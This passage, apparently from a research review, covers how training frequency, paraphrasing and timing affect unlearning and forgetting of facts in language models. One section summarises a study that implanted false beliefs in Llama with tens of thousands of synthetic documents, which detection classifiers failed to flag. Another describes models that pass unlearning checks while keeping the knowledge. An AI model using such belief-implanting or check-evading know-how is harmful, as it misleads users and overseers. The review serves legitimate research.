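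### Tenfold repetition in small models

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gives a person's birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. The researchers picked the wording of each sentence at random from a pool of templates. They showed the models the biographies of one sixth of the people (the high-count group) ten times as often as those of another sixth (the low-count group). They also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, none of whom were in the high-count or low-count group.

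By the end of training, the models scored close to 99% on completing biographies and about 80% on the unseen questions, with little difference between the two groups. This equal start matters because unlearning can otherwise look more successful on facts the model barely knew.

Krishnan and colleagues then ran unlearning on questions about one attribute at a time. After gradient ascent on questions about employers, the 20-million-parameter model scored below 20% on those questions for both high-count and low-count people. When they gave it the start of a biography to complete, it scored about 20 points higher on the high-count people, a difference that the questions alone had not shown.

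A simplified form of NPO produced a similar pattern. Training the model to answer "I don't know" did not, and biography completion stayed at 98% or above for both groups. Repetition therefore seems to matter when a method lowers the probability of the answer itself, but not when it teaches the model to refuse, which leaves the fact in place.

The models learned all the biographies in one training run, so the training stage can't explain the 20-point difference. But the high-count group got more wordings as well as more repetitions, because the researchers drew new templates each time. The low-count facts weren't rare either, since training made 100 passes through the data and even these biographies appeared at least about 100 times. The usual TOFU finetuning makes five passes. The experiment also tested only two levels of repetition, so it doesn't show how the effect grows between a handful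 of exposures and thousands.

Krishnan and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the biographies while losing the ability to answer the questions, and concluded that complete erasure becomes harder as models grow. However, they used a learning rate of 0.0002 for the two smaller models, but a rate of 0.00008 and more weight on the retain set for the two larger ones. Gentler unlearning might leave more of the biographies intact at any size, so the trend with model size is weaker evidence than the effect of repetition.

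### Counting facts in a real corpus

Krishnan and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining corpus is public. They used three sets of questions, on capital cities, who wrote which books, and assorted encyclopedia facts. For each fact, they counted how often the subject and the answer occur within 200 tokens of each other in the corpus. They ran unlearning on either frequent or rare facts and used facts of medium frequency as the retain set. The median frequent fact occurred about 170 times as often as the median rare one for books, 360 times for capitals and 820 times for encyclopedia facts.

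Rare facts were easier to unlearn in all three sets. When general ability fell by a similar amount, the model's score on reworded questions dropped further for rare facts than for frequent ones. In some runs the score for frequent facts also dropped substantially, but the model could still recognise these facts. When the researchers showed it a question with the correct answer and asked whether the answer was true, it kept at least 99% of its original score. For rare facts, the score on this true-or-false test fell too.

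The counts only roughly measure how often a fact appears in the corpus. For example, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice* counts as a rare book because its full title occurs near Shakespeare's name only 128 times, although the corpus surely mentions *Othello* far more often. Errors like this put common facts in the rare group, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it is.

A more serious problem is that frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways. A model learns far more related facts about China than about Aruba, and those connections could protect the fact that Beijing is China's capital. The GPT-2 experiment helps address this problem because it assigned attributes to invented people at random, and the people who appeared more often had no richer connections than the others. Together, the two experiments make a good case that exposure by itself makes facts harder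 to suppress, though neither included a retraining test.

### Popular facts and common sense

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a stand-in for frequency. Their benchmark, UNLamb, contains 11,600 questions, and in the main runs they tried to remove either the 1,160 most popular or the 1,160 least popular facts. They concluded that popular facts are harder to remove, and more so in larger models.

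Before unlearning, the researchers finetuned each model on all 11,600 facts. The released Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.05 out of 1 on the rarest 15% of the facts and 0.54 on the most popular 15%. After finetuning, it scored 0.97 and 1.00, respectively. The model therefore learned nearly all the rare facts in finetuning but already knew about half of the popular ones from pretraining. This makes UNLamb close to a test of whether it matters where the model learned a fact, since both groups received the same finetuning and differ mainly in how much the model had learned about them in pretraining.

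The table shows how much of the reference answers Llama 3.1 8B still produced after unlearning, both for the facts it was supposed to forget and for the others.

| Method | Rare targets | Other facts | Popular targets | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
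| NPO | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Gradient difference and RMU lowered scores on popular facts less than on rare facts, but gradient ascent and NPO lowered them much more. With those two methods, targeting popular facts also caused a larger drop in scores on other facts. With NPO, though, that drop was about a quarter of the drop on the targeted facts, whether the targets were rare or popular.

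Borisiuk and colleagues' own results for Llama contradict their claim that popular facts consistently need more aggressive settings. When they targeted 15% of the facts with gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate they tried, the score on popular facts fell to 0.50, while the score on rare facts fell only to 0.94. In the same group's DUET experiments, popular facts were also easier to remove than rare ones from a finetuned Llama.

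The results for Gemma 7B fit their conclusion better. The four methods cut its score on rare facts by 30% to 46% of the starting value, and its score on popular facts by 3% to 19%. But after finetuning, Gemma had scored only 0.46 on the rare facts, compared with 0.91 on the popular ones, and partly learned facts may be easier to remove.

The claim about model size has little support either. After finetuning, the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models scored only 0.16 and 0.21 on the rare facts, so there was almost nothing to remove. Borisiuk and colleagues say the effect of popularity is clear only in the 8-billion-parameter model.

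In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) compared encyclopedic facts, such as who directed a film, with commonsense relations, such as what an object is used for. Writers seldom state commonsense knowledge because it is so common. In Llama 3 8B, the commonsense relations were much harder to unlearn, and gradient ascent and NPO had limited effect on them. Dahal and colleagues suggest that common sense is more deeply embedded in the weights.

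That may be right, but the researchers didn't measure how often either kind of knowledge appeared in the training data. Common sense is also what a model could best reconstruct from its other knowledge, so the result fits the repetition, redundancy and entanglement explanations equally well. The results also varied greatly by model. On encyclopedic questions, gradient ascent raised the share of answers the model failed to produce from 0.07 to 0.24 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.99 for Mistral 7B. The researchers report the commonsense test only for Llama, on which gradient ascent had little effect for encyclopedic facts either.

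### Paraphrases and shared passages

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models invented facts entirely through finetuning, using either one text per fact or three paraphrases of it. They then applied gradient ascent or task-vector subtraction. For the latter, they trained a copy of the model until it had memorised the forget set, then subtracted the change in its weights from the original model.

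They measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention by strengthening the unlearning step by step. At each step they recorded how much the model still knew of the targets and of the other facts, relative to where it had started. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 if both kinds of knowledge decline at the same rate, and higher if the targets go first. The effect of paraphrasing depended on which facts had the extra wordings:

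- Paraphrases of the targeted facts alone made unlearning harder.
- Paraphrases of the facts to be kept, and no others, made it easier.
- Paraphrases of everything also made it easier.

Paraphrasing every fact has a small benefit. In the first version of their study, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) compared models that had seen three wordings of every fact with models that had seen one. The three-wording models did at least as well on this score in 19 of 24 comparisons, but the average gain was about 0.03.

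This is mostly compatible with the redundancy explanation, under which a fact with several routes to it should be harder to remove, because the score also counts what the model keeps. Extra wordings may protect any fact that has them. If only the targets have them, the targets survive unlearning better than the other facts. If the other facts have them too, the model keeps more of those facts, and the trade-off can improve even though the targets are harder to remove. Krishnan and colleagues gave the model extra exposure to one group of people but not to the retain set, so their result matches the case in which only the targets have paraphrases.

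Wu and colleagues propose another reason for the benefit. A model that sees a fact in several wordings may form a more general representation of it, which an unlearning method can then target with any wording. The experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations. They also don't separate the effect of varied wording from that of repetition, since a model given three texts per fact also sees each fact more often.

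The case in which every fact has paraphrases is the closest match to pretraining, because the web repeats both the facts people want to remove and the facts they want to keep. This redundancy could explain why it takes strong unlearning to remove a pretrained fact. It explains less well why removing such a fact should do more damage to the model's other knowledge, as some of the comparisons of real and invented people found.

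How facts are grouped in a text may better explain that damage. Wu and colleagues also taught models from paragraphs that combine all the facts about one person, such as birthplace, job, spouse and children, then tried to remove single facts and keep the rest of each paragraph. In the first version of the study, the scores for three models averaged 0.52, which means the methods destroyed the neighbouring facts almost as fast as the targets. The models had learned the facts about as well from paragraphs as from single sentences, so a difference in starting knowledge doesn't explain the failure.

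Two changes helped. When the researchers targeted whole people, so that no paragraph mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, every score rose by 0.02 to 0.13. When they targeted single facts again but gave each fact its own sentence within the paragraph, the scores rose by 0.09 to 0.14.

So finetuned facts can be very hard to remove selectively if the model learned them from prose like that in a pretraining corpus. TOFU also seems to be easy partly because each of its texts covers one fact about one author, and the forget set always includes every text about each author it covers.

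### Facts implanted with thousands of documents

Finetuning can be far more thorough than training on a few hundred short sentences, which may make only the relatively superficial changes that Deeb and Roger suspected. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they finetuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. A language model wrote the synthetic documents, which included imitation news articles, textbooks and academic papers, to fit a world in which the claim is true.

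This number of repetitions is comparable to how often a fact can appear in pretraining. In the corpus that Krishnan and colleagues searched, the novel *Outlander* occurs near its author's name about 24,500 times, which places it among the frequently mentioned books.

Slocum and colleagues asked whether the model treated the implanted claims like things it had learned in pretraining. They tested this in three ways:

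- Use: the model had to apply the claim in a task that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.
- Resistance to challenge: they told the model that it had just learned something false and should rely on common sense, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
- Internal representation: they trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and checked how these classified the implanted claim.

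Unless an implanted claim was blatantly false, the model usually used it in related tasks and defended it in debate, and the classifiers tended to label it true and the original fact false. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained classifiers specifically to detect implanted falsehoods, but these failed on the most plausible claims, including every claim about events after the model's training data ended. The knowledge generalised less well when the researchers finetuned a model on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, so variety mattered as well as volume.

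The method failed on claims that contradict basic science or history. After finetuning on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. Forty thousand documents had not displaced the original knowledge, which presumably has support from much else that the model had learned. Claims about minor recent events contradicted far less of the pretraining data and were easier to implant.

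A model can therefore make more than shallow use of finetuned knowledge. Slocum and colleagues never tried to remove the facts they implanted, so it is unknown whether such knowledge also becomes hard to unlearn. Running the retraining test on these models would be an informative next step that takes few resources. If plausible implanted facts came back as readily as real historical dates do, the ease of removing random birthdays would depend more on how researchers taught them than on when.

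### Separating the training stage from the exposures

The decisive experiment outlined earlier would need only one model, which would be taught comparable invented facts in the same way during pretraining and finetuning. Researchers could invent several thousand people, give each a random birth year, and assign them at random to three groups. They would scatter documents about the first group through pretraining, use documents about the second for finetuning, and leave documents about the third out of training. Within each of the first two groups, some people would have ten documents about them, some a hundred and some a thousand.

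The researchers would then unlearn both taught groups with identical methods over a range of strengths, and compare them at equal retention cost. Finally, they would run the retraining test on each group separately. The people the model never saw would show how much of the score comes from practice with the question format. A recovery rate that corrects for this would be

corrected recovery = (A_unlearned − A_never) / (A_original − A_never)

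Here A_unlearned and A_original are the unlearned and original models' accuracies on held-out facts after retraining, and A_never is the unlearned model's accuracy on the people it never saw. If these are 45%, 85% and 25%, the corrected recovery is 20/60, or one third. A value of zero would mean that the retraining test detected no remaining knowledge of the facts.

If the two groups had the same corrected recovery at each number of documents, exposure would explain the usual gap and provenance would add nothing. If the pretrained group recovered better at every level, something about the stage would matter. The researchers would then have to find out what, because "stage" covers several differences:

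- Timing: much more training follows a fact that the model saw early in pretraining, unless the researchers add unrelated text after finetuning.
- Concentration: finetuning packs the facts into a short run, while pretraining scatters them among unrelated text. Slocum and colleagues found that without the added web pages their models brought up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions.
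- Training settings: a new stage often starts with a fresh learning-rate schedule and optimiser, as it did for each of the four finetuning stages in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*.
- The training signal: pretraining covers every token of a text, whereas finetuning on questions often covers only the answers.

Equal exposure also wouldn't guarantee equal knowledge before unlearning, because models forget some of what they see early in pretraining. So it would be worth running a second comparison in which researchers adjust the number of documents until both groups start with the same recall.

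In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) show how to build a stronger control, a second model that never saw the targeted facts. They took small open models with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on text that included four invented facts to forget and four to keep. For the control, they repeated the same training without the four facts to forget. Without the facts to keep, a researcher could pass the test just by restoring the model from before the extra training.

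Training is partly random, so two retrained controls built in the same way will differ. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt their control, its loss on individual facts typically shifted by up to 0.9 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms), and by up to 2.9 in the noisiest family of models. An unlearned model whose loss differs from one control's by less than this may therefore be as good as a retrained one.

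Matching the control on familiar wordings is also weak evidence that a fact has been removed. Across 45 combinations of model and random seed, some unlearned models looked adequate on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings of the facts they were supposed to forget, their loss was on average 2.8 nats lower than if they had never learned them, making the right answer roughly 17 times as probable. Test questions therefore need wordings that appear in neither the teaching nor the unlearning.

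Comparing outputs can fail to detect remaining knowledge, even with new wordings. Yang and Yeung took models that had learned the facts and subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of the forbidden answers, which left all the knowledge in place. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered models passed every check that relied on their outputs. They note that retraining would reveal the knowledge, because a model that still has it relearns it at once.

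The experiment also needs facts that a model can't guess from the rest of its training data, such as random birth years. Invented authors like those in TOFU would be a poor choice, because the rest of the dataset makes many of the answers about them partly guessable. A model retrained without a tenth of the TOFU authors still had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on questions about the missing authors, compared with about 8 on unrelated new questions.

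Yang and Yeung's models had already finished their original pretraining, so the study didn't test facts learned earlier. It also used only four facts to forget per run. Its control would work in the larger experiment, as would a substitute that requires no extra training, which is to test each unlearned model on additional invented facts that no model has seen. Using more unseen facts also increases statistical power. If four forgotten facts all rank below four unseen ones, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 70. With sixteen unseen facts, it is 1 in 4,845.

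No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made the full comparison. Wu and colleagues left the pretraining side to future work because of its cost. The closest work is *Hubble* (2025), a set of paired models in which one of each pair was pretrained with specially inserted texts and the other without. The largest models have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens.

*Hubble* tested whether RMU and two other methods could remove passages from little-read books and personal facts that had been inserted into a model's training data. The benchmark for successful removal was a standard model trained without the insertions. None of the methods brought the model trained on the insertions to that benchmark on the targeted material while preserving its other knowledge.

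This covers the pretraining half of the experiment, including the control. The finetuning half would require no new pretraining run. Somebody could finetune the standard model on the same inserted texts, repeating each text as often as it occurs in the pretraining data, and then apply the same three methods.

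## How facts are gained and lost as training proceeds

Pretraining and finetuning differ partly in timing: when a fact first appeared in training, how long training kept reinforcing it, and how recently it last appeared. The comparisons of real and invented facts change all three at once. The founding year of the WHO probably appeared early in pretraining and many times afterwards, and the model then went through other training before anyone tried to remove the fact. Facts about a TOFU author appeared only during one short finetuning run. Researchers can separate the three aspects of timing by inserting invented facts at known points in training and tracking how well the model learns and retains them.

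### The rise and decay of a new fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining OLMo from published checkpoints (copies saved during training) at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted 120 passages, written by GPT-4, about invented things such as a government of Mars under a politician called Zorgon. The model saw 40 passages ten times in identical words, 40 ten times in different words, and 40 only once. Repeated exposures were 100 training steps apart, and ordinary pretraining then continued for about 1,500 steps.

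The researchers measured the log-probability the model assigned to the last phrase of a test sentence. Some sentences were copied from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements from the passage.

Each exposure raised the log-probability at once, and it then sank again as training moved on to other text. To describe the decline, Chang and colleagues define retainability, the share of the gain that is left:

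R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ_before is the log-probability before the first exposure, ℓ_peak is its highest value in the 50 steps after the last exposure, and ℓ(t) is its value t steps after that peak. R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model has lost everything it gained. Plotted against the logarithm of t, R falls in roughly a straight line:

ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁)

The paper calls this a power law, though the formula describes logarithmic decay. A larger constant a means faster forgetting. These are the constants for the 7-billion-parameter model:

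| Inserted text | Test sentence | 170B tokens | 500B tokens | 1.5T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | From the passage | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Same words | Paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Same words | Combination | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Different words | From the passage | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Different words | Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Different words | Combination | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

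The formula doesn't state the base of its logarithm, but it must be 10. An appendix gives the points at which R should reach zero as values of "log(Tokens)" between about 10.9 and 12.1. With natural logarithms, these would be 54,000 to 180,000 tokens. A single training step uses 4.2 million tokens, so the model would have lost each fact before the next step was over, which didn't happen. In base 10, the zero points fall between roughly 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens. The constant a is then the share of the peak gain that disappears each time the number of steps grows tenfold.

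Take the passages shown in different words at the 170-billion-token checkpoint, tested on sentences from the original passage. The constant is 0.20, and the zero point is 10^11.34, or about 219 billion tokens, which is 52,000 steps. So

R(t) ≈ 0.20 · log₁₀(52,000/t)

This gives 0.74 after 10 steps, 0.54 after 100 and 0.34 after 1,000. The model loses as much of its gain between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The zero point is an extrapolation, since the researchers followed the facts for only about 1,500 steps and the line would have to stay straight for about 35 times as long to reach zero.

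Repeating a fact in identical wording produced a larger jump than varying the wording, but also faster forgetting, and the two groups ended at a similar level. Web text usually repeats a fact in varied wording, so facts from pretraining should fade a little more slowly than facts repeated in one fixed wording.

### Early and late in pretraining

The amount of prior training made little difference to how well the model learned a new fact. The improvement after an exposure was no larger at 1.5 trillion tokens of training than at 170 billion, though it was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in one with 1 billion.

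Forgetting slowed at the last checkpoint for passages repeated in the same words, but the table shows no consistent slowdown for varied wording. The learning rate had dropped from 0.00028 to 0.00010 by then, which could explain the slowdown because smaller steps disturb existing knowledge less. Chang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving all three checkpoints the same constant learning rate. The slowdown disappeared, and for sentences from repeated passages *a* even increased, from 0.29 at the first checkpoint to 0.35 at the last. They used smaller batches in this test to save computing power, so the conditions weren't quite the same as in the main experiment, but the result makes it unlikely that further training itself makes a network better at retaining facts.

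Batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes in one training step, also affects forgetting. When the researchers cut it from 2,048 to 128, the value of a increased to between 0.24 and 0.32 and the zero points dropped to between 2 and 9 billion tokens. At the middle checkpoint, one zero point fell from 234 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 85. Most of that drop occurred because a batch 16 times smaller requires 16 times as many steps for the same text, but the model also forgot about five times faster per step. Finetuning usually uses small batches, so a million tokens of finetuning may erode older facts more than a million tokens of pretraining would.

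### The learnability threshold

If the model meets a fact again before the last gain has faded, the gains can accumulate until the model can state the fact. If the gain fades completely between exposures, each exposure starts from nothing, and the model never learns the fact however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap at which the model can still learn a fact the "learnability threshold". This is a hypothesis they drew from the decay curves, and they didn't test it by showing facts at different intervals. They also expect the threshold to vary between facts, for example with the number of related facts in the data.

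A rough calculation shows what the hypothesis implies. Suppose that every exposure adds the same gain, that each gain decays as in the example above, and that the gains simply add up. Let T be the number of tokens between exposures and τ the zero point of 219 billion tokens. After long training, the gain that remains just before the next exposure is

G = 0.20 · Σₖ log₁₀(τ/(kT)), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, … while kT < τ

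in units of the peak gain from one exposure. For a fact that appears every 100 billion tokens, G is 0.08. It is 1.7 for a fact that appears every 10 billion tokens and 19 for one that appears every billion. In a run of 1.5 trillion tokens, these facts would appear 15, 150 and 1,500 times. The exact values mean little, because Chang and colleagues fitted the decay to facts that the model had seen ten times in quick succession. But under these assumptions the gain levels off at a height that depends on how often the fact keeps appearing, and it drains away once the fact stops appearing. When the model first saw the fact hardly matters.

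### How much exposure lasts

*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) tests the extreme case of a single exposure near the start of training. Speck and Shepard trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, eight in each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with one that contained a 194-token passage. The passage was about a real musician in the first condition, about an invented person in the second, and made of random characters in the third. The fourth condition had no replacement. Models with the same random seed were bit-for-bit identical until that step, so any later difference between them came from the replaced sequence.

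Fifty steps later, models trained on one passage predicted it better than models trained on the other. Their loss was lower by 0.039 nats on the passage about the invented person and by 0.044 nats on the one about the musician, and it was lower for all eight seeds. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference for either passage.

The evidence of forgetting is good only for the invented person. There, the final measurement could detect a difference of 0.025 nats, so it would have shown an effect of the original size. For the musician, it could detect only differences of at least 0.079 nats, nearly twice the original effect, so it could have missed the passage's effect even if none of it had been lost.

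Replacing the sequence also changed the model's weights. By the end of training, their distance from the weights of an otherwise identical model trained without the replacement was 44% of the distance between models with different random seeds. This distance was almost the same whether the passage was English prose or random characters. A model's weights can therefore end up far from where they would have been without a piece of text, even when the model has no detectable knowledge of that text. This makes distance in weight space a poor measure of whether an unlearning method has removed something.

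In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) asked how much exposure to a fact a model needs during pretraining to know it at the end. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and taught it four of the fictional texts from Chang and colleagues' dataset, each in up to 10,000 paraphrases. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the answers to questions about the texts. The program inserted more paraphrases when this probability was below a slowly rising target, and fewer when it was above.

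The model eventually answered 25% of the questions correctly. This took 26 million tokens, or about 0.003% of the training data for each text. If we guess 500 tokens per paraphrase, the model saw each text about 13,000 times, or once every 16 million tokens. That is thousands of times more often than the learnability threshold, below which nothing accumulates. A model needs far more exposure than this minimum before it can answer questions.

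This is probably more than the minimum. The program had to keep the probability on target throughout training, although only the final level matters for the finished model, and Bordt and Pawelczyk note that the machine-written paraphrases may have been less informative than natural text. Even so, the contrast with finetuning is large. The TOFU models reproduce answers almost perfectly after seeing each question and answer five times. Those models are larger, and researchers test them on the same questions they were trained on. The test also comes immediately after finetuning, whereas a fact learned in pretraining has to survive billions of tokens of other text.

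Heavy repetition can have an effect that lasts long after the repetition ends. In the same training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted questions from standard benchmarks, with their answers, during one early stretch. The model then trained on about 150 billion tokens of other text. Most of the advantage on these questions faded, but it was still statistically significant for questions the model had seen 144 times. The calculation above, in which every gain eventually falls to zero, may therefore be too pessimistic about facts repeated many times. However, the advantage was also significant for questions seen only four times and not for those in between, which the researchers attribute to differences between the groups of questions.

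### Pretrained facts as survivors

These results matter for unlearning because of how researchers choose the facts to remove. Benchmarks such as RWKU and DUET keep only questions that the model can already answer. If the model can answer a question about a fact from pretraining, training has usually reinforced that fact many times, and the fact has survived an enormous number of updates about other things. The model has already lost most of the facts that were easy to dislodge. Finetuned facts have not been filtered in this way, because researchers usually try to remove them right after teaching them.

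Finetuned facts may look more fragile than pretrained ones simply because the comparison includes all the weakly learned finetuned facts, while weakly learned pretrained facts have tended to be lost earlier in training.

A study of grammar supports the idea that continued reinforcement determines which knowledge a model keeps. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it continued sentences such as "Sue cried because" with "she". Accuracy reached 0.94 by step 925 but fell to nearly zero by step 3,500 as the model came to favor the more common "he", although the data still contained examples supporting the rule. When trained on children's stories, where the rule has much more support, the model kept it in all nine runs.

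The researchers then edited a single corpus to weaken another rule, the use of "an" before a vowel. The more often they replaced "an" with "a", the lower the final accuracy fell, from 0.96 to 0.00. These are rules of language rather than facts, and losing "she" to a stronger competing pattern isn't quite the same as losing a birthday. In a family of larger public models, the pronoun rule no longer collapsed once models reached 410 million parameters, so model size also matters.

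The selection argument has a gap. A fact that survives the accidental disturbances of ordinary training could still give way to gradient ascent, which pushes directly against the answer. Selection is also hard to separate from repetition. Facts survive largely because the data repeat them, so either account could explain why frequent facts are harder to unlearn. To separate the two, researchers could compare facts that appear equally often in the corpus. If selection has its own effect, facts that the model has held steadily across many checkpoints should be harder to unlearn than those it keeps losing and regaining. None of the unlearning studies seems to have made this comparison.

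### What new facts do to old ones

Several studies found that finetuning on other facts can badly damage pretrained facts, which would be unexpected if pretrained facts were so durable.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. They counted a fact as highly known if the model's most likely answer was right every time, and as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even in repeated random sampling. Then they finetuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

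The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about facts it already knew, and it lost older knowledge as it learned them. After 5 to 10 passes through a set of only unknown facts, it had learned few of them and answered 95.6% of held-out questions about highly known facts correctly. After 50 passes, it had learned them all but answered only 55.8% of the held-out questions correctly. The same amount of training on highly known facts left it at 98.4%, so the loss came from learning new facts rather than from long finetuning itself.

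In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models and looked for the cause. They finetuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts.

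How much the model forgot depended less on the number of new facts than on their subjects. It forgot more old facts as it learned more new ones about invented places with realistic names, but even a million new facts about places with random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts damage old ones when the model represents their subjects in similar ways.

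This also qualifies the decay rule, since a fact fades when later training interferes with it, not just because training continues. Time in Chang and colleagues' formula is a proxy for the amount of interfering training, because ordinary web text touches on nearly every subject.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that much of the damage is avoidable. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy. During the rest of the finetuning, they added a penalty whenever the model's predictions drifted from the copy's. The model still learned nearly as many new facts, while accuracy on the old ones dropped by only about 2 points, so the forgetting evidently wasn't caused by a lack of capacity to store facts.

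Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that small models trained only on invented biographies learned in three phases. The models first picked up general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. They then reached a plateau, during which they had learned nothing about any particular person but were forming the attention patterns that let them look up a person by name. This plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. After it, the models started to link people to their details.

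The model may retain almost nothing about a person who appears in the training data only before those patterns have formed, so appearing first is no advantage. Finetuning starts with the patterns already in place, which may partly explain why five exposures are enough for TOFU when pretraining seems to need thousands.

When Zucchet and colleagues finetuned these models on new people, the models' knowledge of the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some old biographies into the finetuning data reduced how much the models ultimately forgot but didn't prevent the early collapse. Further training on only a subset of the old biographies didn't cause a similar collapse.

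### Facts that disappear and come back

Recall of old facts can collapse before the model learns any new ones, which is odd if new facts overwrite old ones. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, October 2026) explains this collapse as a loss of access to the old facts. In some settings, the old facts even come back while training continues on new facts alone.

The researchers split the possible answers for each attribute, such as cities or employers, at random into two halves. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, one with answers from the first half and one with answers from the second. Then they finetuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of the first group went through three stages:

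- Collapse: it dropped quickly, well before the model had learned the new facts.
- Recovery: it partly returned as the model learned them, although the old facts never reappeared in the data.
- Erosion: it then declined slowly and didn't return.

When the new answers came from both halves, there was no collapse, and recall of both old groups simply declined little by little.

A simplified model shows why. Write the input that stands for fact i as

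kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1−α) · eᵢ

where μ is a component that all facts share, for example because their sentences have the same form, eᵢ is specific to the fact, and α sets how much they share. A training step on a new fact b shifts the internal representation of an old fact a by an amount proportional to −(k_b · kₐ)δ_b, where δ_b is the error signal from the new fact. The specific components point in nearly unrelated directions, so k_b · kₐ is close to α for every pair. Averaged over the new facts, every old representation therefore moves by about the same amount, −α times the average error.

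If all the new answers lie in one half, the errors point in the same direction and shift all the representations together, which pushes every prediction towards that half. Old answers in the other half become less likely, but the representations keep their positions relative to one another, so the information that distinguishes the facts remains.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each representation to a fixed size. As the common shift grows, normalisation shrinks the part specific to each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this starts to interfere with them too, so training reverses the shift, and the old facts become readable again as a side effect. Small changes specific to each fact still accumulate throughout and cause the lasting decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part of the change from the trained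 model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

They then tested a real pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. Finetuning on invented people with random details caused the same collapse, recovery and erosion in facts the model knew from pretraining. Finetuning on real products and their manufacturers caused a decline with no recovery. The researchers suggest that a product's name gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it. Most of the old facts were still in the model, since removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored them, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. They tested only this one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differ in other ways.

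Pretrained facts may therefore be easy to suppress but hard to erase, and some of the damage that Gekhman et al. and Kaplan et al. measured may be suppression. Both studies took their new facts from the same collection of questions as the products in this experiment, and both judged the old facts only by the model's answers.

The same mechanism might explain the result of the retraining test. Unlearning hundreds of dates at once could push all of them in a common direction, and retraining on some of the dates would undo the push for the rest. Palit and colleagues didn't study unlearning, so this is only a hypothesis. One test would be to remove the main direction of an unlearning update and check whether the facts return without retraining.

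### Reinforcement and recency in finetuning

More reinforcement can also make a finetuned fact last longer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then continued training on unrelated facts. They tested the models separately on producing an answer and on telling a right answer from a wrong one.

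The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and they kept the ability to recognise it longer. When training switched to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while recognition declined gradually and then levelled off. Recognition levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the facts before the switch. The training stage was the same throughout, so the extra training must have made the difference.

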